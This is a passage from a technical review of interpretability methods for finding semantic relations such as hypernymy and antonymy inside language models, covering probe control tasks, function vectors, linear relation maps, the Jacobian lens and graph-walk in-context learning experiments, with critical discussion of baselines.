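where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two activations. The learned matrix $W_r$ lets every number in one activation interact with every number in the other, so the limit on linear probes no longer applies. The study also includes 500,000 unrelated pairs, keeps forms such as *leg* and *legs* on the same side of the split, and subtracts the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors. Under these conditions, the words in directed relations such as hypernymy still occupied fairly distinct regions. Their logical properties were only moderately well encoded, for example that hypernymy becomes hyponymy when the words change places.

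### Control tasks and selectivity

A sufficiently powerful probe may do well because it has learned the task itself from the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to recognise 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels follow no rule, the probe can only memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

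A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses meaningless labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

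*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had indicated that it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe. An activation that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random label easy to learn.

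A bigger problem for relation probes is that selectivity doesn't show whether a probe used the relation or a shortcut. With a lexical split, no test word appears in training, so memorised labels don't help and every probe scores at chance on the control task. If the false pairs end in random words, a probe that has only learned to recognise general nouns will do well on the real task and fail on the control task. It will look perfectly selective, because random labels remove both the relation and the shortcut.

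Shuffling labels only among examples that share the suspected shortcut, a restricted permutation test, is more informative than shuffling them across all examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, with average AUROC gains of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For word pairs, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among pairs that share a second word, which requires both true and false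 pairs for each second word.

### Four relations in three models

Diera and Scherp trained linear probes on activations from Pythia-70M (a small model built for interpretability research), GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing among the five labels (the four relations and "random") would be right about 20% of the time. The table shows the probes' accuracy for each type of pair.

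| Type of pair | Pythia-70M, layer average | GPT-2, layer average | Llama 3.1 8B, layer average | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Accuracy rose with model size for every type of pair. Diera and Scherp report the same order of difficulty in all three models, with antonymy easiest and synonymy hardest. But in Llama, hypernymy had a lower average accuracy than synonymy, and the two were nearly tied at their best layers. Spelling may partly explain the high accuracy for antonymy, since none of the filters excludes pairs like *happy* and *unhappy*.

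None of the false pairs in this study were made by swapping the second words of true pairs. A pair like *dog, vegetable*, which matches a word with the wrong category, would show whether the probe detects hypernymy or just a general word next to a specific one.

Diera and Scherp place most of the evidence in the middle layers. They rely on the centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

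$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$. On a scale from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last), the result was close to 0.5 for every relation and model. But equal accuracy at every layer also gives exactly 0.5, and accuracy that climbs steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 gives only about 0.52. The measured accuracies were quite flat across layers. The best layer was 0.02 to 0.09 above the average, and its position varied without a clear pattern. The results are at least as consistent with information spread through the whole model as with information concentrated in the middle.

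Diera and Scherp claim that models encode hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. They swapped the two words in the test sentences and exchanged the labels *hypernymy* and *hyponymy* to match. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on the hypernymy pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on the hyponymy pairs. Accuracy also fell more on the hyponymy pairs in the smaller models.

It could, however, be a sampling artefact. A reversed hyponymy pair is a hypernymy pair, so it should score about as well as the original hypernymy pairs, but the scores were 0.65 and 0.88. Diera and Scherp drew the two sets separately and allowed no overlap, so the sets may differ in how general or how common their words are, and the probe may have used those differences. Using the same pairs in both orders would remove them. It is also unclear whether the more robust direction is hypernymy or hyponymy, because the study gives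 *dog, animal* as its example of hypernymy in one place and *animal, dog* in another.

Diera and Scherp tested whether they could change the probe's answer using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and altered the top 256 in Llama, or 296 in the smaller models. Adding a relation's features to random pairs switched the probe's answer to that relation for a net 66% to 79% of pairs in Llama, but at most 9% in GPT-2 and 25% in Pythia. Removing the features from true pairs switched the answer away from the correct relation for 24% (synonymy) to 62% (antonymy) of pairs in Llama, and at most 21% in the smaller models.

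They interpret hypernymy as redundantly stored because adding its features had a strong effect (69%) and removing them had a weaker one (35%). Hyponymy showed a similar pattern (75% and 41%). The two relations differed more in the probe's margin, its preference for the correct relation over the runner-up. Removing features lowered the standardised margin by 0.94 for hyponymy and 0.18 for hypernymy.

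As a control, Diera and Scherp altered equal numbers of random features, which had less than a tenth of the effect of altering the selected features. They had selected those features for their large weights in a probe and then measured the effect on the probe, so a large difference was to be expected. The interventions show only that a small set of features can control the probe's output in Llama.

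### "Is a kind of" or merely similar

A probe for hypernymy may be measuring similarity instead, because robins are birds but also resemble a typical bird much more than carpets do. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They asked four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable. Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models can't answer from known facts. A model that relies on categories should answer yes for every bird, whereas one that relies on similarity should answer yes more often for things that resemble birds.

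The dataset contains 2,016 true pairs from 44 categories and an equal number of false ones. For each category, half of the false members were the most similar non-members and half were the least similar. One similarity measure is based on people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, and the other on how words are used in text. By the first measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to *bird* than a penguin is (0.82), while a cabinet (0.08) is far away.

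The models' answers matched the categories for 79% to 85% of the pairs with the odd-one-out measure, and for 84% to 90% with the text-based one. The probability of a yes also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 for the odd-one-out measure and 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based one. Even a model that used only categories would show part of this correlation, since members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are. But the probability of a yes also rose with similarity within each group.

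The causal test is a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". Copying that part from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from no to yes. Distributed alignment search uses 3,000 training examples to learn which part to copy. On other examples, with the odd-one-out measure, copying at the best location produced the predicted answer 80% to 85% of the time. The best locations were around the end of the second noun, in the early to middle layers.

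Because the search is trained, it could produce a spurious effect. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore ran a control similar to Hewitt and Liang's, replacing *yes* and *no* with the irrelevant words *chart* and *view*. Scores were always lower with the irrelevant words.

They then tested only the hard cases, the dissimilar members and the similar non-members. The score fell from 85% to 67% in Gemma 2 9B and by 17 or 18 points in the other three models. They concluded that category and similarity are entangled in the models' activations. With the text-based measure of similarity, though, the drop was only 3 to 5 points, so the degree of entanglement depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The models probably also make more mistakes on the hard cases without any intervention, in which case some of the drop reflects the models' own judgement.

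In another version of the experiment, closer to ordinary relation probes, the researchers trained the search only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so category and similarity led to the same answers. The part it found worked very well on new examples of the same sort (up to 95% in Gemma 2 9B), but in every model it worked much less well on the hard cases. A probe trained on *robin, bird* and *robin, carpet* has the same ambiguity in its training data.

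### How far a probe depends on its prompt

Diera and Scherp also tested their Llama probes on prompts not used in training. Average accuracy across layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with the new sentence *A occurs with B*, and to 0.55 with the two words alone. At the best layer, accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 with the new sentence and fell to 0.74 with the two words alone. They conclude that the relation signals mostly don't depend on the prompt, but this conclusion relies on the best of 32 layers, and the probes lost much of their accuracy at a typical layer.

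Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the problem more systematically with a different concept, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build a vector for this concept from prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and paired them in all 36 combinations, using identical task texts. Two vectors built from the same pair of framings but different texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Vectors from different pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

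The choice of framing could reverse the relationship between model size and the strength of the signal. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the two ranged from -0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations of framings. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given combination was largely the same on different test items, and two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. On Noël's measure of how reliably the method ranks models, where 1 is perfect, a single combination of framings scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

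The test set also had a shortcut, since a classifier that only counted words separated its two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built from shuffled labels still reached 70% to 116% of the scores in an earlier publication. These experiments did not involve semantic relations, and different wordings of *A relates to B* may well agree more closely than Noël's framings did. But researchers often build concept vectors for relations in the same way, so it would be sensible to train on several sentences and test on others.

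In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested whether relevant prompts produce better activations than irrelevant ones in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They placed instructions in front of texts and trained probes to classify the texts by toxicity, sentiment, topic or logical entailment. They compared relevant instructions with instructions for other tasks, strings of random words, and no prompt.

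They found no consistent advantage for relevant prompts. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's activations generally improved with any prompt, including random words, while GPT-2's got worse with all of them. For topics, even the relevant prompt did not significantly improve BERT's activations. These are small, older models and the tasks concern whole texts, so the result may not apply to word pairs in current models. The task prompts that Schiekiera and colleagues used in larger models seemed to help, but they weren't compared with random words, so the improvement doesn't show that relevance was the cause.

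## Example lists and linear maps that isolate a relation

A probe trained on word pairs has to separate the relation from everything else the pairs have in common. Researchers can also keep the relation fixed, vary the words, and look for what stays the same inside the model. But prompts that share a relation usually also share other things, such as their layout and kind of answer.

### Function vectors

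To complete the list *hot: cold, tall: short, big:* with *small*, the model has to gather the information it needs at the last colon. In 2023, Todd and colleagues showed that a small set of attention heads carries a summary of the task at that position, and that this summary, which they called a function vector, still works when moved to another prompt.

To build one, the researcher first runs the model on many correct lists for a relation and averages each head's output at the last token. The words differ from list to list, so whatever a head writes about *hot* or *tall* mostly averages out. The researcher then runs the model on spoiled lists, whose examples no longer follow the relation. Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers, as in *hot: short, tall: cold, big:*. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct lists and measured how much more likely the right answer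 became. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this effect for head $a$ as

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the spoiled list, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar a$ is the head's average output over the correct lists. The researcher averages the effect over many lists and tasks and keeps the heads with the largest values (20 in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 in the 70B version). The function vector for antonymy is the sum of those heads' average outputs on antonym lists.

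Shuffled answers make a good baseline because the shuffled list has the same words, punctuation and length as the correct one. A head that responds only to the prompt being a list of short adjectives produces similar output for both lists, so transplanting its output should change little. With an unrelated text as the baseline, that head would wrongly appear to represent the relation. Opiełka and colleagues illustrate a variant that replaces the first words instead (*house: cold, eagle: small*), which breaks the relation but also changes the vocabulary.

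Adding the antonym vector to a prompt with no examples, such as *fast:*, can make the model answer *slow*. In Opiełka and colleagues' tests, this worked 50% of the time in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model.

The baseline helps find heads that matter for the task, but their output may encode more than the relation. Their average output keeps everything the correct lists share, so if every list has the same layout, averaging over more lists won't remove information about it, just as adding words from the same two lists did not remove word frequency from the animal direction.

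### The same relation in another format

To see how much of the vector reflects the prompt's format, Opiełka and colleagues presented antonymy, categories (*table: furniture*) and translation in three ways each: as open questions in English, as open questions involving another language, and as multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. They used 50 lists of five examples for each version.

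For open-ended questions, the function vectors for antonymy were similar in English and French and differed from those for categories. The vectors from multiple-choice lists formed a separate cluster, in which those for antonyms and categories were similar. Using all three versions of the antonym lists to search for attention heads barely helped, as 89% of the top 100 heads were the same as before.

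They then chose heads by a different criterion, using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they made a table of how similar its outputs were for every pair of lists. They made a second table with a 1 wherever two lists shared a relation and a 0 elsewhere. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. A head scores high if its outputs are similar for all antonym lists, whatever their format, and different for category lists.

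They summed the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector, a term that usually means the difference between two averages. Vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

Heads chosen because they cluster by relation will show such clusters, and the 8B model has 1,024 heads to choose from. But luck probably doesn't explain the best head's score of 0.75, since the same kind of search for the relations *previous* and *next* found nothing above 0.16. A more serious worry is that a head could also score well by registering parts of speech, since antonym lists probably contain more adjectives than category lists in any language or format.

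The causal test deals with this better because it mixes two relations in one prompt: *indoor: outdoor, noise: bruit, western: eastern, add: ajouter, export:*. Both *import* and the French *exporter* are reasonable answers. Adding the antonym concept vector made the antonym more likely, and vectors from French lists worked about as well as those from English lists. Function vectors had a stronger effect than concept vectors when they came from English lists, but a weaker one when they came from French lists. The comparison slightly favours the concept vectors, because the researchers picked the best layer for them on this task but used a recommended layer for the function vectors.

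With vectors from multiple-choice lists, both methods fell almost to the baseline. So the three heads carry a signal for antonymy that transfers between languages but is not independent of format. Without examples in the prompt, the concept vector produced the right answer only 14% of the time in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model. It may help the model choose between relations that the prompt already suggests, without supplying what the model needs to apply them. This would fit the paper's finding that the concept vector can indicate the correct relation even when the model gives a wrong answer.

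The method failed on *previous* and *next*. Some lists used familiar sequences (*Monday: Tuesday*), and in others the answer was the letter or word before or after a marker in a row of symbols. The concept vectors clustered by task rather than by relation, although the 70B model correctly answered 98% of the familiar sequences and 62% of the marker tasks. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a reusable notion of "next". They link this to its results on letter puzzles, where accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to 10% with the mildest reordering they tried and 0% with the heaviest.

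They acknowledge that the relation could exist in a non-linear form that their method misses. The two kinds of task are also very different. A model can recall that Tuesday follows Monday, but it has to search the prompt to find the item after a marker. People call both "next", but a model could solve both without any shared representation.

### Moving a relation between two sentences

A sentence that names a relation can isolate it, as a list of examples can. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, copied activations between prompts that differ in both subject and relation. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second asks for the language of Japan. The researcher copies the last token's activations from the first prompt into the second, at every layer from the bottom up to a chosen one. The model should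 answer *Tokyo* if the copied activations contain only the relation, and *Paris* if they also contain the subject.

The table gives their results for countries and capitals.

| Last layer copied | Relation only (*Tokyo*) | Relation and subject (*Paris*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

All ten relations they tested followed this pattern. At layers 9 to 17, 82% to 91% of answers showed that only the relation had transferred. The design is neat because a leak of the subject would produce a distinct, recognisable answer. However, the test covers only one position in the prompt, and at those layers the subject's information is still present at the subject's own token.

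### A relation as a linear map

A function vector is a single vector, the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a relation could instead be a map that turns the activation of the subject into that of the object:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ might be the activation for *France* at a middle layer and $o$ the activation for *Paris* at a later layer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every country.

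They took the map from the model's own computation. Let $F(s)$ be the later activation that the model computes from $s$ in a prompt that states the relation. Near an example $s_n$, calculus gives

$$F(s) \approx F(s_n) + J_n (s - s_n)$$

where $J_n$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Averaging $J_n$ over the examples gives $W$, and averaging $F(s_n) - J_n s_n$ gives $b$. If the model's computation bends a lot between one country and another, the averaged map will fit badly.

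Estimating $W$ from Jacobians takes very few examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. Eight word pairs supply only 32,768 output numbers, far too few to determine $W$ by ordinary regression. The Jacobians supply the remaining information because they come from the model and not from the pairs. Researchers who use regression instead can compensate for the lack of data by penalizing large entries in $W$.

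In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian method to five hierarchies: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For a prompt such as *Tokyo is part of*, the map goes from the child (*Tokyo*) to the parent (*Japan*). They ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", in the space of the children's activations. To classify a child, they picked the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's activation.

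They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for instance fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model got right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a linear classifier and 40% for averaging the children of each parent. Although the test branches were new to the maps, each parent's direction still came from correctly labelled pairs that included that parent.

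They also tried to change the model's answers. For *Paris is part of*, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if the model then ranked *Germany* above *France*. This worked 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. Outranking the original parent is easier than ranking first among all the answer choices, which the new parent did in only 31.1% of cases in a related test, up from 1.0% before the edit.

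A map fitted on one hierarchy often identified parents in another quite well but rarely changed the model's answers there. A single map for all five hierarchies identified parents with 66% accuracy and succeeded in changing answers 36% of the time. These results suggest that the model doesn't use the same "parent of" map everywhere. Qwen3 14B also showed a wide gap between identifying parents and changing answers, at 74% and 35%.

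One experiment changed only the direct parent and then tested whether the higher levels changed too. After an edit meant to move an Asian city to a European country, for example, the model should also place the city in a European region and in Europe. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed as intended in 30% of such cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Many of the continent changes therefore can't have followed from a changed country. The direction for a country such as France probably also contains some information about Europe.

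### What the map has to beat

To check that their method does more than distinguish specific concepts from general ones, Sakata and colleagues paired every child in the test with a wrong parent from the same level of the same hierarchy. With these shuffled parents, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.007 in Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.018 or less in the other three models.

The contrast is less informative than it looks. The control shuffled only the answer key and left the map and the parent directions unchanged. A method that picks the true parent 75% of the time can match a key with no true parents at most 25% of the time, and only when its mistakes coincide with the wrong parents in the key, so the low score follows mostly from the high one. The low score does confirm that the method isn't just separating levels, but comparing 0.75 with the score of a random guess would confirm that too. A stronger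 control would shuffle the parents before fitting, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do with labels, and check whether the whole procedure also scores well on an arbitrary hierarchy.

Another baseline skips the map and looks for the object near the subject. If *Paris* is already close to *France*, this baseline can find the capital, and the map adds little. A pilot experiment in a forum post illustrates this. The evidence is weak, since the experiment covers six relations in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the forum automatically rejected the post under its ban on AI-written text. The experiment fitted linear maps and simple offsets on 2,000 pairs per relation, tested them on 250 new pairs, and counted how often the right object was among the ten nearest of 16,648 candidates.

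| Relation | With the map | Without the map |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| Capital | 24.4% | 22.4% |

For capitals, the map raised accuracy by two percentage points, or five of the 250 test pairs, so closeness alone was nearly sufficient. For native languages, the map greatly improved accuracy.

But the 0.0% is a very easy baseline to beat. A person's activation isn't close to that of any language, so a map can do better just by landing somewhere among the languages. Setting $W$ to zero would leave $o \approx b$, the same point for every person. If the ten languages nearest to that point are common ones, this constant map could score well without using anything about the person. In a follow-up, a baseline that always proposed French had 88.9% precision in the experiment's separate fact-checking step. A fair test of a relation map should therefore compare it with a constant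 answer as well as with the unchanged subject.

### Invented subjects

Researchers can also test a relation on subjects the model knows nothing about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models about invented subjects, such as which country Tedoso Hall is in. They used 15 relations with 200 subjects each. The correct response was to decline, so they counted any definite answer as a hallucination.

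For each relation, they also fitted a linear map by regression on real subjects and measured how well it worked on held-out ones:

$$\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat o, o) - \cos(s, o)\big]$$

where $\hat o$ is the map's prediction. The second term is the no-map baseline, so a relation doesn't score well just because its subjects and objects are already close.

The country of a landmark scored 0.94, for example, and the chief executive of a company 0.62. Models made up answers more often for relations with a higher score, and the correlation across the 15 relations was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that when a relation is close to linear, the model can produce a plausible object from almost any subject, which makes missing knowledge harder to detect.

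Lu and colleagues never applied the maps to the invented subjects, so the result is still a correlation between two properties of relations. A constant map would again raise the score wherever the objects resemble each other, as countries do, and a short list of possible answers may also make the model more likely to guess. They found that their score adds information beyond simple statistics of the objects, but they acknowledge they could not fully separate the two explanations.

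### Concepts that the prompt never names

Some prompts chain two relations and leave out the concept in the middle. To complete *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*, a model could first work out *spider* and then recall how many legs a spider has. Or it could have learned a direct association between webs and the number eight.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a way of looking for the missing concept, which they published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens uses the same calculus as the relation maps, but it averages over ordinary text instead of prompts for one relation. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

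$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The matrix $W_U$ turns a final activation into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers.

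At the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *spider* appeared in the lens, although it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word also has its own direction, a row of $W_U J_\ell$, which allowed the researchers to test whether the model used the concept. They measured how much of the *spider* and *ant* directions the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest alone. In symbols, with the two directions as the columns of $V$,

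$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step prompts, a swap with a random concept from the same category produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The *spider* direction might already contain some of the answer, 8, in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

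Another control tested whether the effect is specific to the lens directions. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part built from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, although it made up only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, or 6% if the researchers held the lens part at its original value. This comparison is considerably more demanding than one with random directions, because the remainder also comes from activations that involve the concept.

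Swaps of this kind can separate a concept from the relations that apply to it. The researchers made the same swap of *France* for *China* in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and each answer changed accordingly. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly present before the swap.

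### Outside tests and criticism of the lens

The lens only has directions for single tokens, a limitation that its developers acknowledge. Barez and colleagues add that even a visible token can be ambiguous. For example, *photo* may stand for photographs or be the beginning of *photoperiodism*. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to concepts longer than one token. The lens paper's comparison with conscious access in humans also drew criticism, notably in the essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, whose author considers the lens an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That dispute is separate from whether the lens can find and change intermediate concepts.

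For relation prompts, the most important criticism is that the lens works for some relations and fails completely for others. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested it on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using lists of five examples. They swapped the last subject in the list, for instance *France* for *Japan*, and checked whether the model gave the new subject's answer. To set an upper limit, they copied the whole activation from a prompt that contained the new subject.

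| Relation | Lens swap | Random change | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product and company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Antonym | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The last column shows that the activation contains what the model needs for antonyms and translation, but the lens directions don't capture it. The lens ranked country words first or second at their own token from the first layer on, whereas it ranked antonym and translation words only around 200th at layer 4.

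Zahedi and colleagues think the averaging is responsible. A name has much the same effect in every context, so averaging preserves its direction, but the effect of a word like *flat*, which has 24 senses in WordNet, depends on its context. Words with more senses did rank lower (the correlation was 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translation). If this explanation is right, a researcher using the lens to compare relations might conclude that the model handles capitals and antonyms by different means, when the words in the two lists merely differ in how many meanings they have.

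In one of Anthropic's examples, a swap did work on an antonym. Given a Chinese prompt for the opposite of *small*, the model output the Chinese word for *big*, and the lens showed the English word *big* at intermediate layers. Swapping *big* for *long* changed the output to the Chinese word for *long*. But this swap replaced the answer, whereas Zahedi and colleagues replaced the word whose opposite the model had to produce. Changing the answer shows that the model represents the opposite, but it doesn't test how the model computes it.

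Zahedi and colleagues also examined two-step prompts, such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The lens showed *Texas* both at the token *Dallas* and at the last token, just before the answer. Swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but the model didn't use the concept at the last token at all.

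## Word sequences generated by walking on a graph

In nearly all the experiments so far, the model could have learned the relation during training. A graph walk over unrelated words can test whether it also picks up relations from the prompt. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. After several hundred words, the model's mean activations for the words formed a recognisable map of the graph's links.

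### The grid, the ring and the honeycomb

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words at random on a 4×4 grid, with *apple* in one corner and *phone* in the opposite one. Each word is linked to the words directly beside, above and below it, for 24 links in all. The table gives three examples.

| Word | Position | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| apple | corner | bird, house |
| bird | edge | apple, car, milk |
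| milk | middle | bird, house, plane, sand |

To write a prompt, the researchers start at one word on the grid and keep moving to a random neighbour, as in *apple bird milk sand sun plane opera*, for up to about 1,400 words. The model receives only this sequence, with no mention of the grid, and nothing in the meanings of *milk* and *sand* suggests that they are neighbours.

Since the walk is random, the model can't predict with certainty which word comes next, but it can learn which words are possible. After *apple*, for example, the next word is always *bird* or *house*. Corner words have two neighbours and the four words in the middle have four, so the walk visits a middle word about twice as often as a corner word (roughly 117 times compared with 58 in 1,400 words).

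The second graph is a ring of ten words, all fruit and vegetables. Here the researchers drew random pairs of neighbours, such as *apple, banana* and then *orange, onion*, instead of taking a walk. The last word of one pair and the first word of the next are therefore usually not linked. The third graph is a hexagonal lattice, like a honeycomb, with 30 words in the main experiment and up to three neighbours per word.

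Neuroscientists had already run similar experiments on people, using pictures instead of words. Park and colleagues note that brain scans in those studies showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

### Mean activations and valid neighbours

Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens of the prompt. They then ran PCA on the 16 averages and plotted the first two components. The best-known plots use activations from layer 26 of the model's 32 layers.

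In a window of 50 tokens, a corner word in the 16-word grid appears about twice on average and a middle word about four times, and some words may not appear at all. The researchers therefore ran a batch of 16 prompts, one starting from each word, so that every word appeared at least once. The blogger jackransome, who replicated the experiment in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), objected that the number of activations behind each average still varies. Jackransome instead averaged the last four occurrences of each word, which gave more stable plots, and the grid still appeared.

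The measure of accuracy is the total probability the model gives to valid next words:

$$\mathrm{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in N(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current word and $N(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours. If the model gives *bird* 0.5 and *house* 0.3 after *apple*, it scores 0.8. It would score 1 by giving all its probability to *bird*, so a high score doesn't require the model to know every neighbour. Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19.

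### Dirichlet energy

A plot can be misleading, so Park and colleagues also wanted a number for how well the activations fit the graph. They used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

$$E_G(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the mean activation of word $i$, $H$ is the table of all these means, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if not. The sum runs over $i,j$ and also $j,i$, so it counts every link twice. (Some researchers halve it.)

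For example, three words are linked in a row, *apple – bird – car*, and each activation is a single number. If *apple* is at 0, *bird* at 1 and *car* at 3, the squared distances along the two links are 1 and 4, and the energy is 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. The table compares this with other positions. Its last column divides the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, linked or not.

| apple, bird, car | Energy | Share of the sum over all pairs |
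|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 26 | 0.93 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined |

Moving *bird* to the midpoint lowers the energy slightly, and putting *car* between the other two words raises it a lot. But halving every number also reduces the energy to a quarter, even though the arrangement is the same. The energy is zero if all three words are in the same place. This is the trivial solution, and it means that a model that represents all three words identically would get a perfect score.

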